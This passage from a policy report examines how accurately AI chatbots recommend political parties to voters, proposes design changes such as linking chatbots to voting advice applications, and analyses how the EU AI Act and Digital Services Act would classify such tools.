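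These results are from February 2025, and the researchers could not reproduce some of them even a week later. Peters and colleagues found that newer models are almost perfectly accurate when given a clear passage about a party's position. A tool built on one of these models would probably make most of its mistakes when its search returned a wrong or vague passage.

The test also covered only five well-established parties. It left out Die Linke and the BSW, so it cannot show whether retrieval helps small and new parties as much as it should. The researchers did not ask either tool to recommend a party, so they did not measure concentration.

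### Changing how a chatbot recommends a party

A chatbot could show a full ranking with scores instead of naming one party, so that a party with a tiny lead would not become the only recommendation. A Japanese voter who opposes constitutional amendment might see the JCP, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democratic Party (SDP) tied at the top, and could choose among them for her own reasons.

The closest test of this design is the half of the Hungarian study in which voters asked for a percentage match with each party. ChatGPT still never gave Tisza a score, and the scores for the same party varied widely between attempts. A ranking therefore needs both an official list of the parties on the ballot and a calculation that gives the same result each time. The list alone is not enough, because Miyazaki and Hall's models still favoured the JCP when given the names of all 11 parties.

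Asking more questions before answering would help voters who have revealed little about themselves, but the choice of questions matters. The JCP and the SDP gave different answers to only one of the Yomiuri newspaper's ten questions, the one about relations with China. A chatbot that picked three of the ten at random would have a 30 percent chance of asking it. A better design would identify which parties were still close and ask about an issue that divided them, as StemWijzer does in its "shootout".

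Asking more questions cannot completely solve the problem, because the chatbots still named the wrong party when the Dutch and Hungarian test profiles gave them answers on a whole set of issues. In the American experiments by Velez, Green and Sevi, a chatbot talked with voters about their concerns, but the researchers did not measure whether the conversation led to a better match.

The most promising change is to let an existing voting advice application (VAA) match voters with parties. The chatbot would turn the conversation into answers to the VAA's statements, the VAA would rank the parties, and the chatbot would explain the result. The parties' positions would come from the parties themselves or from the VAA's researchers, and a party's fame could not affect the calculation.

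The chatbot could still misread the voter. Someone who writes that asylum policy is out of control probably wants fewer asylum seekers, but she has not said whether she wants her country to leave the EU's common asylum system. The chatbot should ask her about that or leave the answer blank, then show her all the answers it has filled in so that she can correct them.

None of the Dutch, German, Hungarian or Japanese studies tested this design, although a test would be simple. Researchers could rewrite a party's VAA answers as an ordinary message from a voter and check whether the chatbot recovered them. If it recovered every answer, the rule would rank that party first, or tied with any party that gave identical answers, so any other result would come from how the chatbot converted the message into answers.

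Publishing accuracy for each party would show which of these changes worked, though it would not improve the advice directly. Supporters of a neglected party would also know not to rely on the chatbot. Outside researchers have begun to publish such figures, as Dormuth and colleagues did for party positions.

### When voting advice counts as high-risk

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes duties on AI systems according to the risks they pose. Point 8(b) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems intended to sway an election, a referendum or how people vote. It exempts tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for scheduling campaign staff. In Recital 62, part of the Act's preamble, the legislators cite the danger of outside interference with the right to vote.

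Companies may sell high-risk systems only after they assess and reduce the risks and make sure that the systems are accurate and that people can oversee them. For voting advice, a sensible accuracy requirement would include a minimum hit rate for every party's voters, though the Act sets no such figure.

In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for consultation. Under the draft, point 8(b) of Annex III covers an AI system that asks voters about their views and presents the closest party. This can include a news outlet's VAA as well as a campaign's tool. A questionnaire with fixed scoring is not an AI system under the Act, so StemWijzer and Wahl-O-Mat should not be covered.

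This puts two products that do the same job under different rules. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) maintains that StemWijzer and Kieskompas show users which parties fit them best, and that this is not voting advice. When an AI system matches users with parties, the Commission treats the result as a recommendation that can steer voters.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because point 8(b) depends on what the provider intends. The Commission looks at the purpose the provider states, including in its advertising, and disregards the system's actual effect. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as an assistant for almost any task, so ChatGPT could fall outside point 8(b) even if it accidentally misdirected many thousands of voters. Point 8(b) would cover a small AI tool for matching voters to parties, even an accurate one. WAHLWEISE might have found it difficult to deny intending to influence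 votes, since it promised users that they could be sure of voting for the party that truly represented their interests.

The draft narrows this gap somewhat. *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), quotes a passage that exempts general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against influencing elections. The Commission's examples are a chatbot that clearly replies that it cannot give voting advice, and one that provides only neutral facts, such as voting procedures and links to parties' websites. EPD concludes that a chatbot without such safeguards can count as a voting advice tool. It also complains that the Commission gives this point too little prominence and does not explain which safeguards are enough.

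On a strict reading, neither chatbot in the Hungarian test would qualify for the exemption, because Gemini recommended Fidesz outright and ChatGPT identified a closest match in many of its answers. But that would not automatically make them high-risk. The draft also requires a high-risk system to be aimed at influencing voters, "not merely be incidentally capable of it", and a provider could argue that its chatbot is not aimed at this.

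The draft could also discourage companies from connecting their chatbots to a VAA's matching rule, which is the most promising design. This feature would be meant to recommend parties, so it would probably make the chatbot high-risk. A company could avoid the duties for high-risk systems by having its chatbot refuse to give voting advice, even if the connected version would have advised voters well.

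### Duties that do not depend on intention

Other parts of the AI Act apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, whatever their intended use. Providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training content, though a summary would reveal little about how often each party appears in that content. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also assess and reduce reasonably foreseeable harms. Simon notes that these include harm to democratic processes.

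A provider could treat concentrated voting advice as one of these harms, test for it and publish the results. But the duty is broad, and a provider might conclude that too few people follow chatbots' advice for it to matter. No official technical standard settles the question either. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and was pointing companies to a code of practice instead.

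The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks to public debate and elections. In April 2026 Liberties said it was an open question whether chatbots counted as search engines under this law, but argued that ChatGPT and Gemini should. Simon wrote after the election that chatbots still did not fit the category neatly, because they compose personal answers as well as find information.

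The DSA covers AI built into a service that already falls under it, as the Commission notes in its draft guidelines. Google Search is such a service, so an AI answer at the top of its results page comes under the DSA, while the same model's answer in a separate app may not. This matters for voting advice because the Dutch election study reported that Google misinformed people who searched for information about party programmes.

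### Should chatbots stop giving advice?

The AP wants providers to prevent their chatbots from giving voting advice, and it would apply the high-risk requirements to any system that gives it. It concedes, however, that chatbots can make information about elections more accessible.

In Simon's account, Liberties would allow providers to give personalised voting advice only if they meet high standards of accuracy, transparency, consistency and accountability. Otherwise they should refer users to official election sites or trusted VAAs. Liberties also wants regulators to close the gap between the AI Act and the DSA by treating chatbots as "democratic-impact systems" whenever they can influence voting. Regulation would then depend on a chatbot's possible effect, so a provider could no longer avoid it by pointing to its intentions.

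The main argument against blocking is that it takes help away from less informed voters, who stood to gain most from Gemini's advice in the German study. A link to StemWijzer helps voters willing to work through 30 statements, but it may not help those who used a chatbot to avoid doing so.

The strength of this argument depends on the chatbot's accuracy. Tisza's voters in Hungary would have lost very little if ChatGPT had refused to advise them, because it almost never identified Tisza as their party. Gemini agreed with the benchmark for nearly 70 percent of the German voters, so a refusal would have deprived more people of good advice, though few of those who matched Die Linke or the BSW. Liberties' conditional approach handles both cases better than a general ban, provided that someone measures accuracy separately for each party. A chatbot that failed this test could still explain what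 the parties propose.

### The legal position in December 2026

The high-risk rules do not yet apply to voting advice. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table combines dates from European Parliament Research, EPD and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| Date | Change |
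|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models begins |
| End of 2026 | Commission due to adopt the final guidelines on high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties under Annex III begin, including those for point 8(b) |

The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

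One reason for the delay is that European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards that companies could use to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The Polish parliamentary election due in autumn 2027 will probably come before the high-risk duties begin, so voters there will depend mainly on the general-purpose model rules, the DSA where it applies, and whatever safeguards the companies choose to adopt.
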